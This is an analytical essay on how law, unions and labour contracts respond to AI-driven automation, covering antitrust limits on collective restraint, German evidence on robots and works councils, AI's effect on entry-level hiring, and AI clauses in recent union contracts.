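Two AI developers that agreed to keep their prices up would therefore break the law, even if they did it to help displaced workers. The agreement might also hurt those workers, since Athey and Scott Morton show that people whom AI has already replaced can lose again when the price of AI rises.

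Firms that agree to delay a technology also risk breaking competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to conspire in this way. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Both agreements slowed a technology that benefited the public, so a court might look more kindly on one meant to save jobs. But a pact like the one in the layoff-trap model would, like a cartel, raise firms' profits by keeping up what customers pay.

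A worthy purpose rarely excuses an agreement not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful in their profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Employers who argued that competition destroys jobs too quickly would probably get the same answer.

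A firm is free to limit automation on its own, and several firms may do so at the same time if each decides independently. Talking about it is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that invited rivals to raise prices, even when no rival accepted. An executive who announces that the company will stop automating jobs if its competitors do the same could attract similar scrutiny.

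Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law that restrains them all, even if it would reduce competition, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Firms caught in a layoff trap could therefore campaign jointly for an automation tax, but they could not agree among themselves to act as if it were already law.

Congress could also exempt agreements about AI from the Sherman Act. It did something similar in 1933, when the National Industrial Recovery Act let industries write codes of fair competition that were exempt from antitrust law. The cotton textile code set minimum wages, limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week and restricted new machinery. The codes also helped firms keep prices high, and the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935. An exemption for AI would also risk raising prices, because the firms that promised to go slowly would profit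 from the increase.

### What a union makes legal

The main exemption today is for labour. The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 protect unions that act alone in their members' interest. Courts have added protection for agreements between unions and employers about wages, hours and working conditions, since collective bargaining would otherwise be impossible.

In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law when it joins businesses in a scheme to control the market. An electricians' union in New York had arranged for local contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and for those manufacturers to sell only to contractors that did the same. This kept equipment made elsewhere out of the city, and prices and wages rose. The Court held that the union could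 lawfully have pursued many of these aims by itself.

*Pennington* concerned the coal industry's wage and royalty agreement. A small mining company claimed that the union had stopped opposing machines, and that in return the large operators had agreed with it to impose high wages and royalties on small mines that could not afford them. The court held that a union may negotiate a contract with one group of employers and then independently seek the same terms from others, but it may not promise the first group that it will impose those terms on their competitors. The small company failed to prove its case when it returned to the lower courts, but another, South-East Coal, later won about $7 million in a similar suit.

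This rule makes sectoral restraint difficult. Employers who sign want assurance that their rivals will pay too, and the union cannot legally give it. The safest solution is for rivals to join the same negotiations. In *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996), the Supreme Court held that employers who bargain jointly with a union may even impose their last offer together once talks reach an impasse.

A contract can also restrict what employers sell if the restriction is closely tied to working conditions. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea*, decided the same day as *Pennington*, a Chicago grocery chain wanted to sell pre-packed meat in the evening, when its butchers were off duty. The union's contract banned the sale of fresh meat after six o'clock. The court upheld the ban because evening sales would have meant either longer hours for the butchers or other staff doing their work. An agreement that a human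 must check an AI's output could be defended in a similar way, but an agreement on the price of that output could not.

### Preserving work, and the duty to bargain

Since 1959, federal labour law has also banned most agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. The ban threatened rules that kept work away from outside suppliers, but in *National Woodwork* (1967) the Supreme Court permitted agreements that preserve work for an employer's own staff. It allowed carpenters to refuse to hang doors that a factory had already cut to fit, because cutting them was traditionally the carpenters' job.

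The 50-mile container rule, which reserved some packing and unpacking for dockworkers, was a harder case. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, thought the union was trying to take work from inland warehouses. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the board to consider what dockworkers had done before containers and how containers had changed that work. The board then upheld most of the rule but objected where dockworkers would repeat work that containers had made unnecessary.

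In 1985 the court rejected that objection too. A union may try to preserve work that a technology has eliminated, even if the result is inefficient, as long as its main aim is to protect its own members' work and their employer has the power to assign that work. The decision gives unions considerable freedom to bargain over AI, but it did not save the container rule, which was struck down under shipping law.

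The law is less settled on whether an employer has to bargain before it automates. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court applied this duty to a company that replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the court held that a company could close part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, though it still had to bargain over the effects on workers, such as severance pay. The court expressly left decisions to automate for later cases.

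Replacing a claims clerk with software looks more like *Fibreboard*, because the company still processes claims and mainly wants to spend less on labour. The employer could argue that the software changes the nature of its business. Even if it loses that argument, it only has to give notice and negotiate in good faith, and it can usually go ahead once talks reach an impasse. Many contracts already give management the right to introduce new methods.

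Workers without a union lack even this right, and only about 6 percent of US private-sector employees belong to one. Their employers can't use the labour exemption to agree with competitors to automate more slowly. European law gives more room to sectoral agreements. In *Albany* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that competition rules do not apply to collective agreements that aim to improve working conditions, and in some European countries the government can extend such an agreement to employers that never signed it.

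## Who gains and who pays when incumbents are protected

German employees have more say over automation than American ones. Unions bargain for whole industries, and in many workplaces an elected council can contest dismissals. German industry also uses more robots per worker than American industry, so Germany provides some of the best evidence on what happens when employers automate but find it hard to dismiss people.

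### Robots in German industry

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compares 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. It divides the robots each industry added nationally among counties according to where the industry's workers were in 1994, so a county with a big car plant counts as heavily exposed. Because strong demand for German cars could have increased both robots and jobs, the paper predicts German robot use from what the same industries installed in seven other European countries.

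Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but local services added about as many, mostly in firms that sell to other businesses. Total employment and average wages barely changed. The table shows how manufacturing employment changed for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, as a percentage of its 1994 level:

| | All counties | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents still at their 1994 plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
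| Incumbents at other manufacturing plants | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Others, from services, other regions or unemployment | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Robots made incumbents more likely to stay at the same plant for 20 years, which offset most of the jobs they lost at other plants. Incumbents therefore accounted for only about a sixth of the total fall in jobs, while people who started work after 1994 accounted for more than half. Three quarters of the additional incumbents who stayed had changed occupation within the plant, usually to better-paid and less routine work.

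Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994, comparing those at the 75th percentile of robot exposure with those at the 25th. Over 20 years, the more exposed workers spent 171 more days with their original employer. Their total earnings were lower by 8.7 percent of one year's pay, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among machine operators, the loss was 41 percent of a year's pay. Workers who stayed at their plant generally gained, and those who had to leave lost.

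The table shows that in counties with above-median union membership, the effect that kept incumbents at their old plant was twice as large as elsewhere, while the loss of jobs for new entrants was less than a third as large. If job protection simply shifted losses from incumbents to young people, entrants should have lost the most where unions were strongest. These counties may differ in other ways, and the estimates are imprecise. Even for Germany as a whole, the fall in entrants' manufacturing jobs is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level under the study's more cautious method, though the rise in retention is.

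### Works councils and investment

German workers can elect a works council in any plant with at least five permanent employees. The council can veto a dismissal, and only a labour court can overrule it. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025), Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker studied 17,721 production workers. Half worked at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and the other half were similar workers at plants without robots.

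The arrival of robots raised workers' chance of staying at their plant by about 4 percentage points at plants with a council, but not at plants without one. Within three years, workers aged 55 or over at plants without a council were about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job. Workers in simple manual jobs roughly kept their pay at plants with a council but took pay cuts at plants without one, which left a gap of about 3.5 percent. Councils improved retention only where employers could easily find replacements, because employers had reason to keep their staff anyway where labour was scarce.

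Findeisen and colleagues conclude that councils do not hinder robot adoption, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on jobs. Only 1.6 percent of plants in the comparison adopted robots. The estimated adoption rate was 0.4 percentage points lower at plants with a council, but the margin of error runs from a rate three quarters lower to one a quarter higher.

Among plants that adopted robots, those with councils made better investments. They had as many robots per worker as the others, but more of their robots were the large, fenced-off kind that produces most. The share of their staff in training was 5 percentage points higher than at plants without a council before installation, and almost 15 points higher during it. Their lead in value added per worker grew from about 12 percent to 30 percent. Well-run plants may be more likely to have both a council and good robots,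 so these comparisons do not prove that councils caused the improvement. But they fit the idea that an employer who must keep its staff will skip barely profitable machines, such as the $2 million bottling machine that was profitable only because it ended the workers' rent.

Evidence on worker directors supports the same conclusion. A 1994 German reform exempted new stock corporations from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while existing ones still had to. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change and found that those with worker directors invested more in capital, though they did not look at robots specifically.

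American research on unions is less encouraging. Barry Hirsch reviewed it in 2004 and concluded that unionised companies invest less than similar non-union ones. The difference from Germany may lie in what workers' representatives can bargain over. An American union can demand higher wages once a company has paid for a machine, and a company that expects this has less reason to buy it. German works councils have no mandate to bargain over wages, so they threaten the return on an investment less.

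### Where incumbents have less protection

Incumbents have done worse in some other countries. Bessen and colleagues found that when Dutch firms automated, their existing workers lost earnings, and older workers were especially likely to leave. Weaker protection cannot be the whole explanation, because Dutch law also makes dismissal difficult and the study covered spending on all kinds of automation.

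The United States has far weaker protection, and earlier research there found that robots reduced both employment and wages. When Dauth and colleagues applied the same method to Germany, the loss of manufacturing jobs was about half as large, and job growth in services offset it. The German pattern was reversed when American cities switched to dial telephones, as existing operators lost the most while younger women found other work.

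Other results do not fit a simple ranking of countries by job protection. Acemoglu et al. (2025) cite a French study that found employment gains even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish one that found no harm to low-skilled workers. Both studies covered a wider range of equipment than robots alone. The works council study is a better test of protection because it compares workers in the same industry and occupation under the same national law.

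### Who bears the cost

The evidence is strongest for young entrants, who lost access to manufacturing but were not necessarily worse off. In German counties with more robots, young people took more service jobs and were more likely to have a degree and less likely to have completed an apprenticeship. Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run. The loss of openings is more direct at plants with works councils. Around the time robots arrived, these plants made about seven fewer hires in half a year than similar plants without a council. The average across all the plants was 14. Total employment did not differ, so the jobs went to existing employees.

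The shift to services could also leave the next generation with less protection. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved to less unionized industries.

Most of the evidence on casual and contract workers is historical, such as the exclusion of the Pacific docks' "B" men from the fund. The German studies provide little evidence about them. Findeisen and colleagues followed people who had worked at a plant for at least two years, which leaves out recent hires and agency workers. Some of the new service jobs may be cleaning, security or computing work that factories used to do themselves. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder found in 2017 that German workers in outsourced jobs earned roughly 10 to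 15 percent less than similar workers. No one has shown how much of this outsourcing resulted from automation.

Better-paid colleagues, such as engineers, also bear part of the cost of protecting machine operators. Findeisen and colleagues report in a summary of their results that works councils limit the earnings gains of non-production staff when robots arrive.

There is almost no direct evidence on how protecting incumbents affects customers. If keeping staff made plants less efficient, they might charge more. The productivity figures show no sign of this, but they can't rule it out, because they are based on value added, which is measured in money and so also rises when a plant raises its prices. Manufacturers that compete with imports have little room to raise prices, but a port or a telephone company with few competitors has more.

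Shareholders probably pay something for strong worker power, though studies have measured its total cost, not the specific cost of protecting workers from machines. David Lee and Alexandre Mas estimated in 2012 that a union's victory in an American workplace election eventually reduced the company's market value by about $40,500 for each worker the union covered. In Germany, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31 percent discount to those where they held a third. Equal representation applies to the largest companies, so some of that discount may reflect size. Neither figure includes the gain from choosing machines better.

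### AI and entry-level hiring

In the occupations most exposed to AI, employers have so far adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates the Stanford researchers' estimates from American payroll records. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones, and the gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Their employment had fallen 11 percent since November 2022, while employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations had grown 10 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job loss.

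Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found in the résumés of 65 million Americans that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired less. In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues compared jobs within the same employer and found that by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones. The change in departures was about a quarter as large as the change in hires. Swedish employers generally have to lay off the newest staff first. American employers face few such rules but have adjusted in much the same way, so dismissal law cannot be the only reason employers adjust mainly through hiring.

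In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence that AI itself caused a fall in hiring. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, when it launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. Large firms find it easier to buy a new product when an existing contract comes up for review, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt Copilot sooner. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so these firms adopted sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

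One year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower. Raymond and Dillon calculate that at firms where the review changed the timing of adoption, adopting Copilot cut technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. The number of experienced engineers hired did not change, but those hired had more experience and more advanced degrees. Employee departures did not rise.

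These results cover one early tool at large firms through mid-2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, though the findings are not very favorable to its product. People these firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. But the design avoids a problem with simpler comparisons, which is that firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more before it arrived. This may explain why another study found that adopters hired more entry-level engineers.

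Researchers still disagree about how much of the wider fall in young people's employment is due to AI. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and job advertisements began to fall immediately. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to causes other than AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI shrinks after accounting for remote work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports the argument that any general hiring slowdown reduces the number of junior workers, even if employers are not biased against them.

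Evidence from past recessions also supports the sceptics. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used American government data to compare the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds with that of people aged 35 to 44. In exposed industries, young people's employment has recently fallen about 16 percent relative to the older group's. In the same industries, it fell about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008 recession. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those slumps, whereas this time their employment has held up.

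Meng and Chen also show that whether the recent decline comes mostly from fewer hires or more departures depends partly on which jobs are counted. Departures account for most of it when every job is counted, including those that start and end within the same quarter, but fewer hires account for most of it when only hires still there at the end of the quarter are counted. The relative decline was larger where union membership was above the median, the reverse of the German pattern. Meng and Chen caution that this doesn't show bargaining caused it.

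The pattern is not universal. A study similar to the Swedish one found no comparable effect in Finland, and Danish research found no decline in early careers linked to firms' use of AI. South Korea looks more like the United States. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), leading technology companies there have stopped recruiting new engineers in annual cohorts. The Bank of Korea thinks newcomers lose out partly because employers find it hard to cut the pay of existing staff.

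Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their gap shrinks when they account for education, is smaller in national surveys, and began to open before generative AI was widespread. They also point out that it kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Together with the Copilot results, this makes it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, especially programming, but the evidence does not support blaming AI for the whole decline.

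### Reaching people who were never hired

A no-layoff clause would have changed nothing at the average firm in the Copilot study. The firm employed 8,000 people and hired 16 fewer each quarter, a change that ordinary turnover could easily absorb. Graduates who never received an offer lost out, and the clause could not protect them because they had no job there. Often they had no union to complain to either.

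The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people, loses 10 percent of its staff each year and normally replaces them all. It installs an AI system, promises not to lay anyone off and stops hiring. After five years it has 590 employees and has kept its promise, but 500 people it would have hired have had to look for work elsewhere. The promise may encourage the hiring freeze, because the firm cannot lay off any new employee it covers. If the promise covers only current staff, the firm can hire newcomers on temporary contracts and let them go first.

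A hiring floor deals with this directly. If the call centre had to replace half the people who left, it would hire about 226 people over the five years and end with 774 employees, 184 more than under a complete freeze. The floor is therefore far more expensive than the no-layoff clause. The rule should count only hires who are still employed after a year, since a firm could otherwise meet it with a series of short trial jobs. It should also specify the kind of work, or a software company could hire junior network staff instead of junior programmers.

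Some governments have pushed firms to employ young people. From 2000, Belgium's Rosetta Plan required private employers with at least 50 staff to employ young people equal to 3 percent of their workforce. From 2013, France subsidized firms that hired a young person on a permanent contract while keeping an older worker. This "generation contract" was meant to protect both groups, but the French Court of Auditors counted only about 40,000 such hires by mid-2015, against a target of 220,000. Voluntary subsidies may do little when a firm sees no use for the extra worker.

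Apprenticeships make an entrant cheaper to employ and give the firm a reason to keep that person afterwards. They also address a shortage that each firm has little incentive to prevent alone. If every employer stops training juniors and plans to hire experienced people from its rivals, the industry eventually runs short of them. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that the slowdown in entry-level hiring could leave such a gap. An industry could charge every employer a levy and pay the money to those that train juniors, but the rules would have to reserve it for new entrants. After Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy in 2017, employers spent much of it on training existing staff, and fewer young people started apprenticeships.

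Workers keep portable benefits when they change jobs. Since 2003, for example, Austrian employers have paid 1.53 percent of wages into individual severance accounts. Such accounts could help casual and contract workers, who rarely stay in a job long enough to earn ordinary severance, but employers pay nothing in until a worker gets a first job. Lodefalk and colleagues point to the same gap in unemployment insurance, which often excludes graduates who have not yet worked. Denmark partly closes this gap by letting new graduates who join an unemployment fund claim benefits a month after they finish their studies.

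A technology levy could pay for similar support, with eligibility based on training for an exposed occupation instead of past employment in it. The fund's administrators would have to judge who would otherwise have been hired, which is much harder than checking a payroll. They could limit claims to people who had recently completed a relevant course, though some of them would not have found such a job anyway. No one has tested a hiring floor or a fund of this kind as a response to AI, so the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that protecting incumbents alone leaves entrants out.

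## AI clauses in union contracts

Since 2023, unions have won contract terms on AI for screenwriters, actors, journalists, nurses and hotel staff. Unlike the dock and coal agreements, few of these contracts charge employers for using the technology. Most require the employer to tell the union about a new system and discuss it, and in some the employer promises that AI will not replace people or cause layoffs. The wording matters because an employer can keep many of these promises and still end up with a much smaller staff.

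### Notice and consultation

The weakest clauses only require the employer to talk to the union. Brown University agreed to notify the union of any AI policies that affect its postdoctoral researchers' working conditions and to discuss them, but it can then adopt the policies unchanged. At Oregon State University, a joint committee on generative AI has to meet only once a year, though the software may change several times between meetings. The AFT (2026), a teachers' union, reprints these and other campus clauses in a toolkit for its local branches. American law already requires most unionised employers to bargain over at least the effects of automation, so a notice clause mainly determines when the talks have to start.

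Even a right to notice of AI use can be hard to win. Ontario's hospital workers cannot legally strike, so an arbitration board writes any contract terms they and the hospitals cannot agree on. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for a clause requiring hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. On 17 August 2026 the board refused, in a ruling covering 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the board thought the existing clause on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The union can cite that finding if a hospital later argues that the clause does not apply to software. The contract expires in March 2027, so the union can soon ask again.

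### Promises not to replace people

Some small contracts make broad promises. In 2026 Eastern Illinois University assured its staff that generative AI "will be used to support Employees' expertise, not replace it". Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, made a similar promise and must also negotiate before it deploys new AI tools. But if software doubled what each ZeniMax developer could do, the company could let half of them leave without replacing them and say that AI was supporting the rest.

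Employers make this kind of promise most readily when they have no plans to replace anyone. A university that expects to need all its lecturers until the contract expires gives up almost nothing. The promise still protects the lecturers if the software improves faster than the university expects.

The City University of New York accepted a narrower rule that is easier to check. The teacher of record for every course "will be in an Instructional Staff title", so an arbitrator only has to look at the timetable. The university could still put more students in each course or let software do the marking.

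Hollywood's screenwriters won their AI rules by striking for 148 days in 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents all the major studios. Under the 2023 contract, text written by AI does not count as "literary material", so a studio can't use it to deny a writer credit. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and can't force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. The guild also kept the right to challenge the use of its members' scripts to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

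A studio may still generate a first draft with AI and hire one writer to fix it. It may also use AI for work the contract doesn't cover, such as summarising submitted scripts. Another part of the same contract does more to protect jobs, by requiring most television writers' rooms to employ at least three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes. This work rule is much like the docks' minimum gang sizes, and enforcing it doesn't require anyone to determine what AI wrote.

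The writers' 2026 contract, which runs to May 2030, keeps the 2023 AI terms and adds little to them. According to the WGA, studios must now give written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence. The talks can cover payment, but the studios have not promised any. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that the guild obtained $280 million for its health plan. This suggests that the guild used much of its bargaining power on the plan.

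### Layoffs and the problem of proof

Eastern Illinois University also agreed not to eliminate union positions through layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools". It can still leave posts vacant when people retire, or lay people off because enrolment has fallen or because of software that is not generative AI.

The words "direct result" are a serious obstacle for a union. In most disputes over a contract's meaning, the union has to prove that the employer broke the contract, but the employer holds the budgets and emails that would show why it cut jobs. Employers also rarely have only one reason for cutting jobs, and they may give different reasons to different audiences. Union supporters told Axios that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs that please investors. Yet since March 2025 New York State has asked employers that file mass-layoff notices whether automation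 was a cause, and in the first year hardly any said yes.

A formula like the one behind Kaiser Steel's employment reserve can avoid some of this argument. Suppose a support centre employs 200 people, who handle a million requests a year, or 5,000 each. It installs an AI system, requests fall to 900,000, and it lays off 50 people, blaming the fall in demand. At the old rate, 900,000 requests would have needed 180 people. Lower demand therefore explains 20 of the layoffs, and higher output per person explains the other 30.

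The formula counts every gain in output as a gain from technology, even when it comes from better training. Output per person also understates what the AI is doing if the AI takes the easy requests and leaves people with the slow ones. The two sides would have to agree on how to weight requests by difficulty and revise the weights as the software improved. That would take work, but they could do it before anyone's job was at stake.

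A ban on contracting out is another way to avoid the question of cause, because an arbitrator has to decide only whether the work has moved away from the people who used to do it. The Canadian Union of Public Employees advises its branches that no single AI clause can protect workers, and that they should also use such bans to stop employers from handing work to AI.

### Severance and retraining

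UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and catering workers, accepts that employers will automate and bargains over the terms. In 2018, when contracts for nearly 100,000 hotel workers were about to expire, the union won what it calls "midcycle bargaining" by threatening to strike in Las Vegas and striking at Marriott hotels. Management must give up to six months' notice of new technology, explain what it does and negotiate before installing it, according to *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), which is based on the union's own report.

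The duty covers both "labor-replacing" and "labor-transforming" technology. The second has mattered more so far, because most new hotel technology has changed jobs without eliminating them. One app assigned housekeepers one room at a time and put VIP guests first, so housekeepers had to push heavy carts back and forth along the same corridors. Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data on this and won back the right to plan their rounds.

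Workers who do lose their jobs get severance pay and recall rights, which let them return if a job opens up. Employers pay for training, and any new jobs the technology creates stay in the union. The 2023 Las Vegas contracts set severance at $2,000 for each year of service, so a casino would owe $20,000 to a bartender who had worked there ten years. If the machine replacing the bartender saved $40,000 a year after its own costs, the savings would cover the severance in six months. The clause therefore compensates workers but would rarely stop a casino from installing a profitable machine.

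Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health-care group whose founder, Henry Kaiser, also founded Kaiser Steel, promises more. The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits it "to re-deploy, not lay-off" displaced staff. Someone who moves to a lower-paid job keeps the old rate of pay for a year, or longer if both sides agree. If Kaiser could not find a displaced worker another job, it had to keep them on the payroll for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*.

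The agreement is still in force and helped staff through the introduction of electronic medical records. But it allows exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances", including "technological changes which impact job classifications". If AI eliminated most of the work of medical coders, for example, Kaiser could invoke that exception. The two sides would then have to review the case together, but the agreement does not guarantee that the coders would keep the usual protection.

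### Paying for synthetic performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, came closest to a technology levy. Its 2023 contract, reached after a 118-day strike, dealt mainly with digital replicas, computer-generated copies of real performers. Studios needed a performer's consent for most uses of a replica. For a synthetic performer, which looks human but copies no identifiable person, they only had to notify the union and bargain.

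Before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA considered a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund whatever it would have paid a union member for the role. This would have removed the whole saving in wages, so a studio would have used a synthetic performer only to get something an actor couldn't provide. Record companies in the 1940s, by contrast, paid the musicians' fund at most a few percent of a record's price.

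The studios refused the levy. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a "nonstarter" because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. A levy costs least to agree to before anyone owes it, but the union had no lost roles to cite at that stage, and it settled for a written test in the contract instead.

In the 2026 contract, studios say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), they must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica is demanding because a replica can do most of what a synthetic performer can, and the actor it copies must consent and be paid. The contract does not define "significant additional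 value", so arbitrators will have to decide what it means.

Much of the clause's deterrent effect depends on the union being able to seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay. Suppose a role pays $50,000, a synthetic performer costs $5,000, and the studio thinks the union would win half of such cases. If damages equalled the actor's pay, the studio would expect to spend $30,000 and would still save money by breaking the contract. If damages were twice that pay, it would expect to spend $55,000, so hiring the actor would be cheaper. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month, which could also disrupt a shooting schedule.

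Some less publicised terms may matter as much. Studios can't use a replica during a strike if the performer could have refused the work, which protects the union's ability to strike. A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for the contract's protections unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts those protections in writing. Other workers without such a term have lost a great deal when their employer changed hands. From July 2027 studios will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

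Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, according to Screen Daily. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that critics in the union thought it would hardly constrain the studios and also objected to its length. The union cannot strike over synthetic performers until 2030, and the technology could improve enormously by then.

Advertisers had already agreed in 2025 to pay for synthetic performers. If a commercial has at least one human in a main on-camera role, the producer owes 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions. A session fee pays for the day's filming, while use fees, which are often much larger, pay for showing the commercial. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), the employers' summary, leaves unclear whether the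 producer owes use fees or only benefit contributions on them.

For an actor with a $1,000 session fee and $10,000 in use fees, a producer pays $13,585, including contributions at 23.5 percent. A synthetic performer would cost about $14,200 in union payments if the producer owes the use fees, but only about $4,200 if it owes just the contributions. SAG-AFTRA says the terms remove the "economic advantages" of synthetic performers, which would be true only if the producer owes the use fees.

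The rule also has a gap when every performer in the commercial is synthetic, because the producer then only has to negotiate over a contribution, "if any", to the benefit plans. A producer therefore owes a fixed payment for replacing one of two actors but may owe nothing for replacing both.

### Joint control over adoption

Kaiser Permanente's 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff, gives workers a formal role in choosing and introducing AI. For *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched 34 negotiators spend more than 150 hours on it. Kochan had earlier advised both sides, and both could comment on a draft, so the study's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

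The two sides disagreed most about timing. The unions wanted a say from the moment someone identified a problem for AI to solve. Managers sometimes thought the earliest realistic stage was planning the rollout, after Kaiser had chosen a product. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to constant grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start all over the organisation. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. If managers don't know which tools Kaiser has installed, a union would probably struggle to monitor them.

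The result was a task force of five union and five management members. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) describes it as "a forum for early engagement to make recommendations" on projects that affect two or more regions. Kaiser must tell the unions about any new AI that monitors productivity. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers can propose uses for AI. But Kaiser may buy and install a system that all five union members oppose. In Germany, by contrast, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a conciliation board's ruling, before it installs software that monitors staff.

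Kochan and colleagues admire the agreement but acknowledge that its preamble sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". They expect workers to gain influence because managers need their cooperation, since staff who help choose a tool find its flaws earlier and resist it less. This is plausible when AI helps nurses with their paperwork, but workers have less influence over a system that Kaiser buys to replace them.

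The agreement survived a dispute over pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser abandoned national talks and negotiated with each local union separately. The two sides still attached the AI terms to every local contract. The Oregon nurses' union OFNHP (2026) told its members that putting key terms in local contracts would strengthen enforcement, because the union could file grievances over them.

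Hyundai Motor's Korean union tried to get a veto over robots in the workplace. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to deploy robots from 2028, starting at its plant in the US state of Georgia. In January 2026 the union wrote that without an agreement "not a single robot" would enter the workplace, according to Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The union also wanted job security and a fixed monthly salary, as Humanoid.guide's *Hyundai workers seek consent rights on Atlas deployment* reports. A fixed salary would protect the income of hourly staff, who could lose overtime to the robots long before they lost their jobs.

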